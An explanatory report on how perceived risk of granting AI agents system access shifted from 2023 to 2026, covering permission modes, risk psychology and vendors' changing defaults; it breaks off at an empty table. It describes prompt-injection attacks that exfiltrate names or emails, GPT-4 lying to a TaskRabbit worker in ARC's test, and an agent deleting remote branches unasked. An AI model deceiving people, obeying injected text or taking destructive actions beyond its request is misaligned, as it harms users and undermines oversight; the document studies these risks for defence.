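# How the perceived risk of giving AI agents system access changed after deployment, 2023 to 2026

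## What is system access, and how can perceived risk be measured?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions toward a user's goal. The model itself only writes text, but the tools can act on that text to change a file, run a program or place an online order. System access is the agent's ability to run commands and to read or change things outside the conversation, such as files, browser sessions, accounts or money. Developers began connecting language models to such tools in earnest in 2023, and by 2026 many programmers routinely used agents with wide access.

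An agent with system access can do harm. Perceived risk is how likely and how severe people think that harm is, as shown by what they say or what they allow agents to do. It can be much higher or lower than the actual rate of harm. To find out whether perceived risk fell as agents spread, and whether it fell for good reason, we first need to know what an agent does when it acts and what counts as evidence of how dangerous people think it is.

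### One coding task, step by step

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents it closely. It usually runs in a terminal, the window where a programmer types commands. A program that engineers call a harness surrounds the model. A University of Maryland course on Claude Code summarizes the process as a cycle in which the model proposes an action, the harness executes it, and the result goes back to the model. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of requesting another action.

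Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model outputs a request to run the tests, which are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as intended. In Manual mode, the harness shows the programmer a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. If the programmer approves, the harness runs the command and adds the output, including any error messages, to the text that the model processes next. Based on that text, the model outputs requests to find and open the relevant source files, which need no approval inside the project folder. The programmer gets another prompt when the model proposes an edit, and another when the tests have to run again after the edit.

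That makes three interruptions for one small repair, and users can reduce them in several ways. An allow rule approves a particular command in advance. Auto mode has a second model review riskier actions and block those it classes as dangerous. Bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts, leaving a few for cases such as a command that would erase the user's home directory. The option that turns it on is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", and Anthropic warns in its documentation that the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions".

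Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can affect. The permission setting controls only whether the agent must ask before it acts, so a bypass session in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it may well be safer than a Manual session on a laptop that stores company passwords. Anyone who treats bypass sessions as a sign of recklessness therefore needs to know how many ran in a sandbox.

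### What the agent can reach

Claude Code runs with the user's own permissions on the machine. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." How much this access exposes depends on the tool.

When an agent edits files in a single project folder, any harm is likely to fall on the user, who can usually repair the damage. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. These copies don't cover changes to databases, remote services or live websites, where mistakes can also harm colleagues and customers. On the severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file scores 0 out of 10, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

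Giving an agent a browser logged in to the user's accounts puts more people at risk, because websites treat the agent's clicks as the user's own. The agent can fill in forms, press buttons and download files. It also reads a lot of text written by strangers. Anthropic, in an account of its browser defences, says that every web page, embedded document and advertisement could carry malicious instructions. Some browser actions are easy to reverse, such as deleting mail, which often stays in a trash folder for weeks. But someone who receives a message sent in the user's name may act on it before the user notices, and once they have read a confidential attachment, the disclosure can't be undone.

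When an agent has access to a payment card, the potential loss is money, and the cardholder bears it first. Recovering the money depends on others outside the session, such as a merchant who accepts a return or a bank that reverses the charge. A spending limit can cap this loss beforehand, but not the loss from exposed secrets.

### Mistakes and prompt injection

One of the two main ways agents do harm is through their own mistakes or overreach. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. No attacker was involved, and the agent took a destructive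 action because it had to interpret a vague request.

The other is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text hidden in a page, file or message and takes it as instructions. It works because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text. While testing its Chrome extension, Anthropic planted an email claiming that messages needed to be deleted for security reasons. While processing the inbox, the agent deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. An attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to put text where the agent will read it, and the user may not be able to see that text. Anthropic's help page for the extension describes a to-do list with invisible instructions to fetch the user's bank statements.

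These dangers call for different precautions. Clearer requests reduce only the risk of mistakes, and keeping the agent away from strangers' text reduces only the risk of injected instructions. A permission prompt could in principle stop either, since both end in an action, but only if the user looks and the action looks wrong. Deleting emails during an inbox clean-up might not look wrong. Anthropic also lists a model pursuing its own goal as a possible cause of harm, but wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice.

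### Four measures of perceived risk

Researchers cannot observe perceived risk directly, so they infer it from one of four kinds of evidence, which differ in whose judgment they reflect.

Surveys measure stated worry. They can reach people who have never used an agent, so they are the only measure that covers the wider public. But answering has no consequences for the respondent, and the answer depends on what the question brings to mind. "An AI that controls your computer" might make one person think of an emptied bank account and another think of a badly named file.

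Approvals and settings in use come from product logs, which show what people do when they have work to finish. Allow rules are better evidence than approvals at a prompt, because writing a rule takes a deliberate decision. Users may press "yes" at a prompt without much thought because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with approving many similar requests. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created at least one allow rule for shell commands. A user who accepts the bypass-mode warning once does not normally see it again, so one decision can account for months of sessions in the logs.

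A default permission setting determines what an agent may do without asking if the user has changed nothing. It reflects both the vendor's judgement of the risk and its commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less. Claude Code used to ask before running commands or modifying files. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This kind of change also distorts usage logs, because people who had never opened their settings became auto-mode users without reconsidering the risk.

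Organisations' rules are the limits that employers set. In Claude Code, an administrator can choose the starting mode for everyone, or forbid auto mode or bypass mode. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Sessions start in Manual mode by default in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Legal duty and liability shape such rules at least as much as estimates of harm do, and the rules bind employees who would have chosen differently.

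The same person can count as alarmed in a survey and completely trusting in product logs. In an invented example, Nadia looks after the website of a small charity. She tells a pollster that she worries "very much" about an AI agent destroying important data, because she is thinking of the donor database. That same afternoon, her agent asks for permission 40 times and she approves every request.

She need not be contradicting herself. The pollster asked about the worst thing that could happen, whereas each prompt asked about one small command. She may also have stopped reading after the tenth. And even if she read every one, she was weighing something that the survey left out. In Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, the psychologists Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber set out a formula for this from earlier work by Weber and others:

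RT(X) = PB(X) − b × PR(X)

In the formula RT = PB − b × PR, RT is a person's readiness to take a risky option, PB is the benefit they perceive in it, PR is the risk they perceive, and b is the weight they give to risk. If Nadia's perceived benefit is 8, her perceived risk is 5 and b is 1, the result is 3, which is enough for her to go ahead. If a better agent then saves her twice as much time, her perceived benefit rises and so does her readiness to let it act, even though her perceived risk has not changed. More permissive behaviour therefore does not by itself show that people have come to see agents as safer.

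### Dread, familiarity and what they predict

Psychologists were studying perceived risk long before AI agents existed. In the 1978 study "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the risk of dying from each, and others rated its benefit to society. All of them then judged whether the current level of risk was acceptable and rated each item on nine seven-point scales, including how new the risk was, how voluntary it was, how well science understood it and how much gut-level dread it aroused.

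Ratings on many of the nine scales rose and fell together. The researchers reduced the scales to two dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying dimensions behind many ratings. The first, dread risk, covers consequences that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening. The second, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects, and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. Work in this tradition became known as the psychometric approach, and Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987) brought it to a wide scientific readership. Its best-known lesson is that dread and unfamiliarity make a technology feel riskier than its death toll would suggest.

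The evidence for dread is good, but the evidence for unfamiliarity is mixed. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. In the 1978 data, only dread and the severity of consequences had correlated significantly with perceived risk, while the correlation for newness was 0.05. In 2013, participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and rated the others in proportion, with handguns highest at an average of 77. Each point toward "new" on a seven-point scale was associated with 14.4 more points of perceived risk. But hazards also scored higher when the people exposed to them knew the risks precisely, and on the combined unfamiliarity dimension, people rated more unknown hazards as less risky. Smoking and handguns help explain this because they are well understood and deadly. The list of hazards dates from the 1970s and by 2013 included hardly anything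 respondents would call new, so it is a poor test of how people react to something that has just arrived.

The comparison between the two studies is more useful for showing what happens as technologies age. In 1978, half of all judgements were that an item should be safer, and 40% were that its risk was acceptable. By 2013, those shares were 25.8% and 66.4%. Fox-Glassman and Weber give two likely reasons: many of the activities had become less dangerous, and people had grown used to them. Their data don't show how much each contributed. The participants also came from different populations, and the League members may have been harder to satisfy.

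Perceptions of individual items changed in different ways. People came to dread commercial aviation much less over decades in which accidents and deaths declined. Nuclear power fell from an extreme position on unknown risk to tenth of the 30 items, yet its average perceived risk was still 64, second only to handguns. Vaccinations moved up on both dimensions even as they became safer, during a heated public dispute about them. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but respondents rated them close to "acceptable as it is". The public can, like Nadia, rate something as very dangerous and still not ask for it to change.

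The theory predicts that as people use AI agents, the risk should feel less unknown and more people should call it acceptable, even if the rate of harm stays the same. Dread should depend on other factors, so it should be low for a programmer who chose the tool, works in one folder and can undo an edit, and higher for someone whose bank or employer runs an agent on their records without asking. A vivid accident could raise dread again at any time. This prediction is about how individuals feel about a hazard, whereas the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes a group coming to accept departures from its own safety standard.

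Familiarity and real improvement can thus produce the same decline in worry, and researchers can't distinguish them with a survey taken at one time. They might be able to by tracking when worry falls and comparing products. If experience with a product calms people, worry should fall with months of use, equally so whether or not the product's safety has improved. If evidence calms them, worry should fall mainly for products whose test results or incident rates improved, and after people heard about the improvement.

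## What did people fear when language models first got tools?

In March 2023, OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and began connecting ChatGPT to outside services. Critics, security researchers and OpenAI itself worried that a model with tools might pursue its own goals, that an attacker might take control of it, or that it might make a mistake.

### ChatGPT plugins

A plugin gave ChatGPT a description of an outside service that it could call during a conversation. The first partners included Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable, and OpenAI suggested that people might use plugins to book flights or order food.

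OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, published on March 23, 2023, warned that the model might take "mistaken or misaligned actions" and that plugins could help people defraud others. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse information users sent to them.

OpenAI responded by limiting what its tools could do. Its browser could send only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. Code written by the model ran in a sandbox with no internet connection. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the code tool less useful but called it the right initial tradeoff. The company also let users in gradually from a waiting list so it could study problems while few people were exposed to them.

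OpenAI argued that releasing plugins early and gradually would let it learn from weak systems. Critics doubted that this addressed the larger danger, because the connections would still be there when the systems were stronger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* objected that plugins would give future autonomous systems easy access to the real world. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, a service that links more than 5,000 apps, and the newsletter said competition had probably pushed it to do so.

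### Models acting for their own ends

OpenAI was worried enough about this to arrange an outside test before releasing GPT-4. In the system card, a safety document appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it argued that power and resources help with most goals, so a capable model might seek them whatever its goal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

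ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. They also tested it on parts of the problem, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces on a server. They found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating by itself.

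One exchange from these tests became much better known than that result. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of a website, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

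The exchange is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a lie suited to the situation to finish a task, but weak evidence that a model would pursue goals of its own, because the testers had chosen the task. They had also given the model a lot of help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which revisits the episode, describes "heavy human scaffolding" in ARC's full technical report.

The reassuring result was also limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. The recommended safeguard against this risk was therefore more testing by experts, and ordinary users could do little about it.

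The system card also describes a danger that doesn't depend on the model having a goal. A tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking a supplier's catalogue. The tester then used them to find chemicals for sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug. The drug was benign, but OpenAI noted that someone could use the same method to find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Asking the user's permission would not help in that case, because the user would be the wrongdoer.

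### Attackers taking control

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), released a month before OpenAI announced plugins, Kai Greshake and colleagues described prompt injection through web pages and other retrieved material, which they called "indirect prompt injection". They demonstrated it on applications they had built for the purpose and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open.

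In *Prompt injection*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) recounted one of the Bing attacks. The researchers successfully attacked the chatbot by hiding text in a web page. The text told it to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, then offer a link whose address contained the name spelled backwards, so that anyone who clicked would send their name to the attacker.

Willison was more worried about assistants that could act. The developer Justin Alvey had built a prototype that searched his email and sent replies on spoken instructions. Willison asked what it would do with an incoming email that told it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger, delete them, and then delete the incoming email too. By default, nothing would stop the assistant from obeying, and the user might never find out.

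Willison worried even more about combinations of plugins. If a user had one plugin for email and another for a customer database, an attacker could send an email instructing ChatGPT to look up customers' addresses and hide them in a web link. Willison showed that ChatGPT would carry out the database part, but he typed the instruction himself instead of receiving it by email. In May 2023, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got ChatGPT to find a user's latest email, summarise it in 20 words, attach the summary to a web address and load that address.

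OpenAI had said that allowing only GET requests in its browser would reduce the risks without eliminating them. Rehberger's attack used another company's plugin, not OpenAI's browser, but it illustrates why. A read-only browser also loads web addresses, and loading an address can send out information contained in it.

Willison recommended that assistants show users the text they were working from and ask for confirmation before doing anything dangerous, such as sending an email. He did not think either was enough, because a user can approve a malicious link that looks innocent. Filters were not enough either, because one that stops 95% of attacks leaves the other 5% for attackers to find.

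People Willison talked to often questioned whether prompt injection was much of a problem. He largely agreed with them about chatbots whose answers only their own user sees. He had, for example, tricked a translation program into talking like a pirate, which did no harm. The same trick became dangerous once the model could send email. His and Rehberger's examples were demonstrations, not thefts from real victims, so they showed that the attacks were possible but not how often anyone would attempt them.

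### Runaway bills and unwanted purchases

On March 30, 2023, a week after the plugins announcement, a developer in Edinburgh named Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to work toward whatever goal the user typed in. Auto-GPT could search the web, store files, and write and run code. OpenAI could control who joined its plugin waiting list, but anyone with a paid account for its models could run Auto-GPT on their own computer.

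According to its README, or introductory page, *Auto-GPT* stopped after each action and waited for the user to type "y" before continuing. A user could instead type "y -N" to authorise the next N commands, which meant approving actions the model had not yet proposed. In continuous mode, the program did not ask for approval. The developers did not recommend this mode, and warned that it was potentially dangerous and "may cause your AI to run forever" or do things the user would not normally authorise.

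AutoGPT's developers advised users to run tasks that needed high security in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one, and disclaimed liability for data loss and system failure. In a later version, they confined the agent's file access to one folder by default and advised users not to lift that restriction unless the agent was in a sandbox where it could do no damage.

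The harm people expected soonest was an unplanned bill, because every pass through the loop sent paid requests to OpenAI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, that accidental charges from OpenAI were the most immediate risk. Kahn also mentioned agents that might buy things or make appointments the user had not intended, and criminals who might use agents for fraud or cyberattacks. Etzioni could easily imagine agents that would be difficult to control, but he placed that in the future. Auto-GPT's developers told users to guard against large bills by setting a spending limit on their OpenAI account and watching it.

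### OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agents

In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI tried to work out who should prevent which harms. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* distinguished between failures, in which the agent does its job badly or harmfully; vulnerabilities, which let an attacker take it over; and abuses, in which someone uses it for harm.

Shavit and colleagues describe an assistant whose user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to let it spend money, and the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the sale. Since any of them could have prevented the loss,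 each can blame the others. The researchers wanted agreed practices so that it would be clear who had fallen short.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposed seven safeguards. Companies and users should test whether an agent suits the task, require approval for high-stakes actions, and give agents cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not have their money spent. Users should be able to see what an agent has done, and a second AI system could monitor it. Agents should be traceable to a responsible person where the stakes are high, and someone should always be able to shut them down.

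The paper acknowledges weaknesses in these proposals. If users had to approve many actions, their consent could become a "rubber stamp". Text that hijacks an agent could also hijack the system monitoring it. An agent barred from an action might email a person and persuade them to do it, much as GPT-4 had got the TaskRabbit worker to solve its puzzle.

Shavit and colleagues also say that none of the seven practices covers how to secure agents against hijacking by attackers, although they expect this to be a significant challenge. By then, researchers had demonstrated hijacking on real products but had not shown a model replicating itself without help. The paper nevertheless discusses preserving the ability to shut agents down more than securing them against hidden instructions.

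Like the Center for AI Safety, the group expected competition to weaken caution. In their hypothetical case, a software company believes a rival is using coding agents without supervision and does the same to avoid losing customers. Every company ends up with insecure code, even if all would have preferred to go slower.

### Anthropic's computer-use release

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released a test version of a feature called computer use. Its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received screenshots and returned mouse movements and keystrokes. Developers had previously built special tools for models, but this model could in principle operate almost any program made for people.

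Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes present-day harm as the company's chief concern. Computer use made it easier for the model to apply its existing skills, and Anthropic judged that it did not require stricter safeguards than those already in place. The post singles out prompt injection because screenshots from an internet-connected computer may contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also took steps against misuse in the upcoming US elections, including steering the model away from posting on social media.

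Anthropic thought later models might pose catastrophic risks and that computer use might make those risks worse. It argued for releasing the feature then, so it could start addressing safety problems "before the stakes are too high". OpenAI had made a similar argument for releasing plugins gradually. The argument is reasonable if companies add safeguards as their models improve, but much weaker if users and competitors come to expect this access before the safeguards are ready.

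Some security professionals were alarmed. Rachel Tobac, the chief executive of SocialProof Security, said she was "breaking out into a sweat" over how criminals could use the tool (Claburn, 2024). She thought the tool would make it easy for attackers to get a machine to visit a website and download malware or hand over secrets, which would let them hack more machines in less time.

Developers had to supply their own computer for the agent to use, as Willison (2024) explained on the day of the release in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. To get them started, Anthropic offered a ready-made container, which keeps the agent's programs apart from the rest of the machine. In its launch announcement, Anthropic encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

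The documentation gave more detailed advice. In a 2025 version, Anthropic suggested using a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, withholding sensitive data such as passwords, and limiting web access to a list of permitted sites. It also suggested having a person confirm decisions with real consequences, including payments and agreements to terms of service. The company warned that prompt injection could still override the user's instructions.

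Anthropic's launch post devotes much less space than the GPT-4 system card to models acting for their own ends. This may reflect a change in what developers worried about, but the comparison isn't enough to show that, because the documents came from different companies and the post introduced a new feature rather than a new model.

### Were the early agents dangerous or just useless?

There was good reason to think the fears were exaggerated. Auto-GPT's developers doubted that it would perform well in complex business settings and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results. Kahn wrote that BabyAGI, a similar program, was "not quite as scary as it sounds". In June 2023, Willison reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was not yet clear that enough people wanted plugins. Willison himself did not regularly use any third-party plugins.

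Tests supported the sceptics' doubts about what agents could do. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers ended runs in which an agent got stuck in a loop. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the model scored 0% on autonomous replication tasks over 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Anthropic's model scored 14.9% in 2024, while people generally score 70–75%. During Anthropic's recorded demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped one recording, losing the footage, and in another it left its task to look at photographs of Yellowstone.

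However, low ability protected people less against harms that took only a few actions. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that even rare errors add up over a long sequence of actions. If an agent gets each action right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a 100-step plan without a mistake about 0.6% of the time and a three-step plan about 86% of the time. Such an agent would probably fail to set up a working copy of itself on a new server, which takes a long chain of correct actions, but it could still forward someone's email to a stranger, which might take three.

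The sceptics were largely right to doubt that the models of the time would act for their own ends, mainly because those models were too weak. Their doubts about attackers were less justified, because Rehberger's demonstration had worked on a product that OpenAI had already released to some of its users. Their doubts about mistakes fall somewhere in between. A less capable agent makes more mistakes, but people also trust it with less, and in 2023 the most likely loss seemed to be an unexpectedly large bill.

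It is hard to tell from users' behaviour which of these fears they had. People who see little benefit in an agent may refuse it access even if they think the risk is small. Someone who gave up on Auto-GPT after it spent an afternoon stuck in loops may never have considered whether it was safe.

The developers' choices are more informative, because some developers gave up useful capabilities. OpenAI blocked its code tool from the internet even though it knew that access would make the tool more capable. That choice is hard to explain except as a response to danger. Anthropic's advice to start with low-risk tasks is more ambiguous. In the same sentence, Anthropic admitted that the model had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, so the advice was partly about reliability.

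Caution based on agents' incompetence should fade as agents improve. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months over six years. At that rate, task length would have grown eightfold in the 21 months between the plugins announcement and the end of 2024. But caution based on prompt injection should remain unless someone finds a defence, and in 2026 Anthropic was still advising developers to isolate computer-use agents and keep sensitive data away from them.

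### Safeguards advised by the end of 2024

Later sections compare this advice with how coding agents and, from 2025, browser agents worked in practice. The entries on sensitive data and permitted websites come from the 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation.

| Safeguard | Who advised it | Harm it was meant to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent in a virtual machine, container or other sandbox | *Auto-GPT*, OpenAI, Anthropic | Damage to the user's computer and data |
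| Do not let the agent run without approval | *Auto-GPT* | Endless runs and unauthorised actions |
| Have a person confirm consequential actions | Willison, Shavit and colleagues, Anthropic | Unwanted messages, purchases and agreements |
| Keep passwords and other sensitive data away from the agent | Anthropic | Theft through prompt injection |
| Allow only listed websites | Anthropic | Exposure to malicious instructions |
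| Begin with low-risk tasks | Anthropic | Costly mistakes |
| Show the user what the agent has read or done | Willison, Shavit and colleagues | Mistakes and attacks that nobody notices |
| Set a spending limit for the model's use | *Auto-GPT* | Runaway bills |
| Make sure someone can shut the agent down | Shavit and colleagues | Harm that continues after someone notices it |

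## How did the default permissions of coding agents change?

At first, Claude Code asked for permission before every edit and command, as Auto-GPT had before it. By late 2026, Anthropic and the maker of the Cursor code editor both used software to review most of the actions that a person used to review. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, worked freely inside a sandbox and asked the user only when it needed to act outside it.

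Many users had loosened their own settings before the companies changed the defaults. The new defaults are therefore evidence of the risks users had already accepted. If the companies had acted first, the change would mostly have reflected the risks they accepted on users' behalf.

### Asking first, and the ways around it

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default as "purposefully conservative". Users could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent kept stopping for approval.

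Anthropic also offered milder ways to reduce the interruptions. A user could answer a prompt with "don't ask again", which also covered similar commands in future. A mode called acceptEdits allowed the agent to edit, move or delete files in the working folder without asking, so the user reviewed the changes afterwards.

Codex had a similar range of settings. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, by the software blogger Daniel Vaughan (2026), gives their names until about mid-2025 as Suggest, Auto-edit and Full-auto. In Suggest, the agent could read files but had to ask before changing anything. In Full-auto, it could edit files and run commands inside its sandbox without asking.

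All three companies also let users switch off approvals almost entirely. On December 17, 2024, Cursor (2024) announced "Yolo Mode", which let the agent run terminal commands automatically, in one line of its release notes. "Yolo", short for "you only live once", is slang for taking a risk without much thought. By 2026, Cursor's nearest equivalent was called Run Everything, which its *Run Modes* page recommends for people who "accept the risk and want zero prompts".

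The Codex option that removes both the prompts and the sandbox is called "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", though users can type "yolo" instead. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* labels it "Elevated Risk" and "not recommended". OpenAI warns that even inside a container, a malicious project could steal anything the agent can reach there, including the user's Codex login details.

Claude Code's "dangerously-skip-permissions" mode has the most obstacles to using it. The first time someone uses it in an interactive session, they must accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks, or the program closes. On Linux and macOS, the program also won't start in this mode with administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. By November 2026, however, Anthropic had added a setting, with "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS" in its name, that removes the remaining prompt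 before commands that would delete something like the user's home directory.

The word "dangerously" in these names is fair evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI thought the features were dangerous, since companies don't usually describe their own products that way. The names are weaker evidence of how users judged the risk, because a programmer can save the whole command under a short alias and never see the word again.

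### How users loosened their own settings

Anthropic's figures for June 2026 show that many users had moved away from the original default. Almost half (49.5%) of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The 62% combines a drastic choice with a mild one, such as clicking "don't ask again" for a command that runs tests. The 25% is a share of sessions, not users, so a person who opens ten sessions a day counts ten times as much as a person who opens one. Anthropic advises running bypass sessions in a sandbox, but it doesn't report how many of them did.

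An allow rule for a single test command changes little, but a rule for any Python command changes nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which it considers practically equivalent. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to run anything. If they are percentages of users with rules, about 24% of all active users did. The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

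Anthropic published these figures when it announced a new default, and they supported its argument that the old one no longer worked. The security company UpGuard had gathered independent evidence a few months earlier. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and counted the commands each file allowed the agent to run without asking (UpGuard, 2026).

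| Permission in the settings file | Share of files | What it lets the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| "find" with any options | 29.0% | Search for files, and run other commands on the results |
| "rm" with any options | 22.2% | Delete files permanently |
| "curl" with any options | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any web address |
| "git push" with any options | 19.7% | Send code changes to a shared project |
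| Any Python program | 14.5% | Run almost anything |
| Any Node.js program | 14.4% | Run almost anything |
| A new command shell | 2.6% | Run any command |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule, which forbids an action outright. UpGuard concluded that many developers put convenience ahead of long-term security, and suspected that many didn't know what they had allowed. The harmless-sounding search tool `find`, for example, has an option that runs any other command on the system.

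The sample is unusual, though, because developers normally keep these files on their own computers. Those who published them may be less experienced than most users or may have been working on hobby projects. UpGuard also counts each file as a separate user, although one person can have a file for every project. This may partly explain why its Python and Node.js figures are lower than Anthropic's, since someone with ten projects appears in Anthropic's count if just one of them has a broad rule. UpGuard sells software that identifies overly broad permissions (Salmon, 2026, *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks*), so it has a commercial reason to find the results alarming, but other researchers could repeat its counts.

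For its 2026 report on AI, LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for software engineering managers, asked how much access teams give their AI tools and agents. *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* (LeadDev, 2026) reports that 81% of respondents said their tools or agents could write to code repositories, which store a project's files and history. Sixty percent said the tools could modify online documents and collaboration platforms, a third said they could write to email, and more than a quarter said they could interact directly with cloud infrastructure. Only 7% said their agents were limited to reading.

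LeadDev's article gives no sample size. Write access also doesn't mean that an agent acts unsupervised. It may still need the developer's permission for each change, and a colleague may have to approve the change before release. It is more worrying that almost a quarter of respondents said agents used the same credentials and access controls as human developers, because an attacker who took over one of those agents could reach everything its developer could.

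LeadDev's respondents still seemed worried. About two in five had introduced new security policies specifically because of AI programming tools. Organisations that had adopted AI widely were the most likely to report both new policies and new risks. LeadDev thinks experience tempers optimism. That may be right, but these organisations may also have larger security teams that find more problems. Still, the results suggest that organisations can give agents more access while becoming more concerned about how agents might use it.

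### How the companies changed the defaults

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview for its Team plan. In this mode, a second model reviews riskier actions in the user's place. Command-line users had to start Claude Code with a special instruction and then select the mode. In the desktop app, it was off by default in an organisation's settings. Anthropic said auto mode was less risky than bypass mode but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

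On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. It cited its findings that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that most of the 1,053 paid testers in an experiment had missed a dangerous command. Months earlier, Anthropic had recommended auto mode for isolated environments, but the announcement no longer advised isolation, and the new default applied to people working on their everyday computers. Anthropic still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

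Users who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch, and nothing changed for those with a pinned setting. Anthropic gave Enterprise customers and those who paid for Claude through its API more time, so that their administrators could review the change. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Automated scripts started in Manual mode if nobody had chosen a mode for them. In these scripts, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has allowed it in advance.

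On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The data it had published in August covered only Claude Code, its programming tool.

Cursor had made a similar change a few months earlier. On May 22, 2026, it deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode, so new users could no longer choose it. They could get the same result by selecting Allowlist mode and leaving the list of approved commands empty, but they had to know this would work. A week later, Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default. In that mode, commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a model reviews most other actions.

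OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer in Codex but removed the strictest approval policy, "untrusted". Under that policy, Codex asked before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the removal to August 20, 2026. The suggested replacement, "on-request", asks only before the agent goes beyond the sandbox. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) describes a test five days later in which Codex would not start until the user removed the old setting.

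| Date | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
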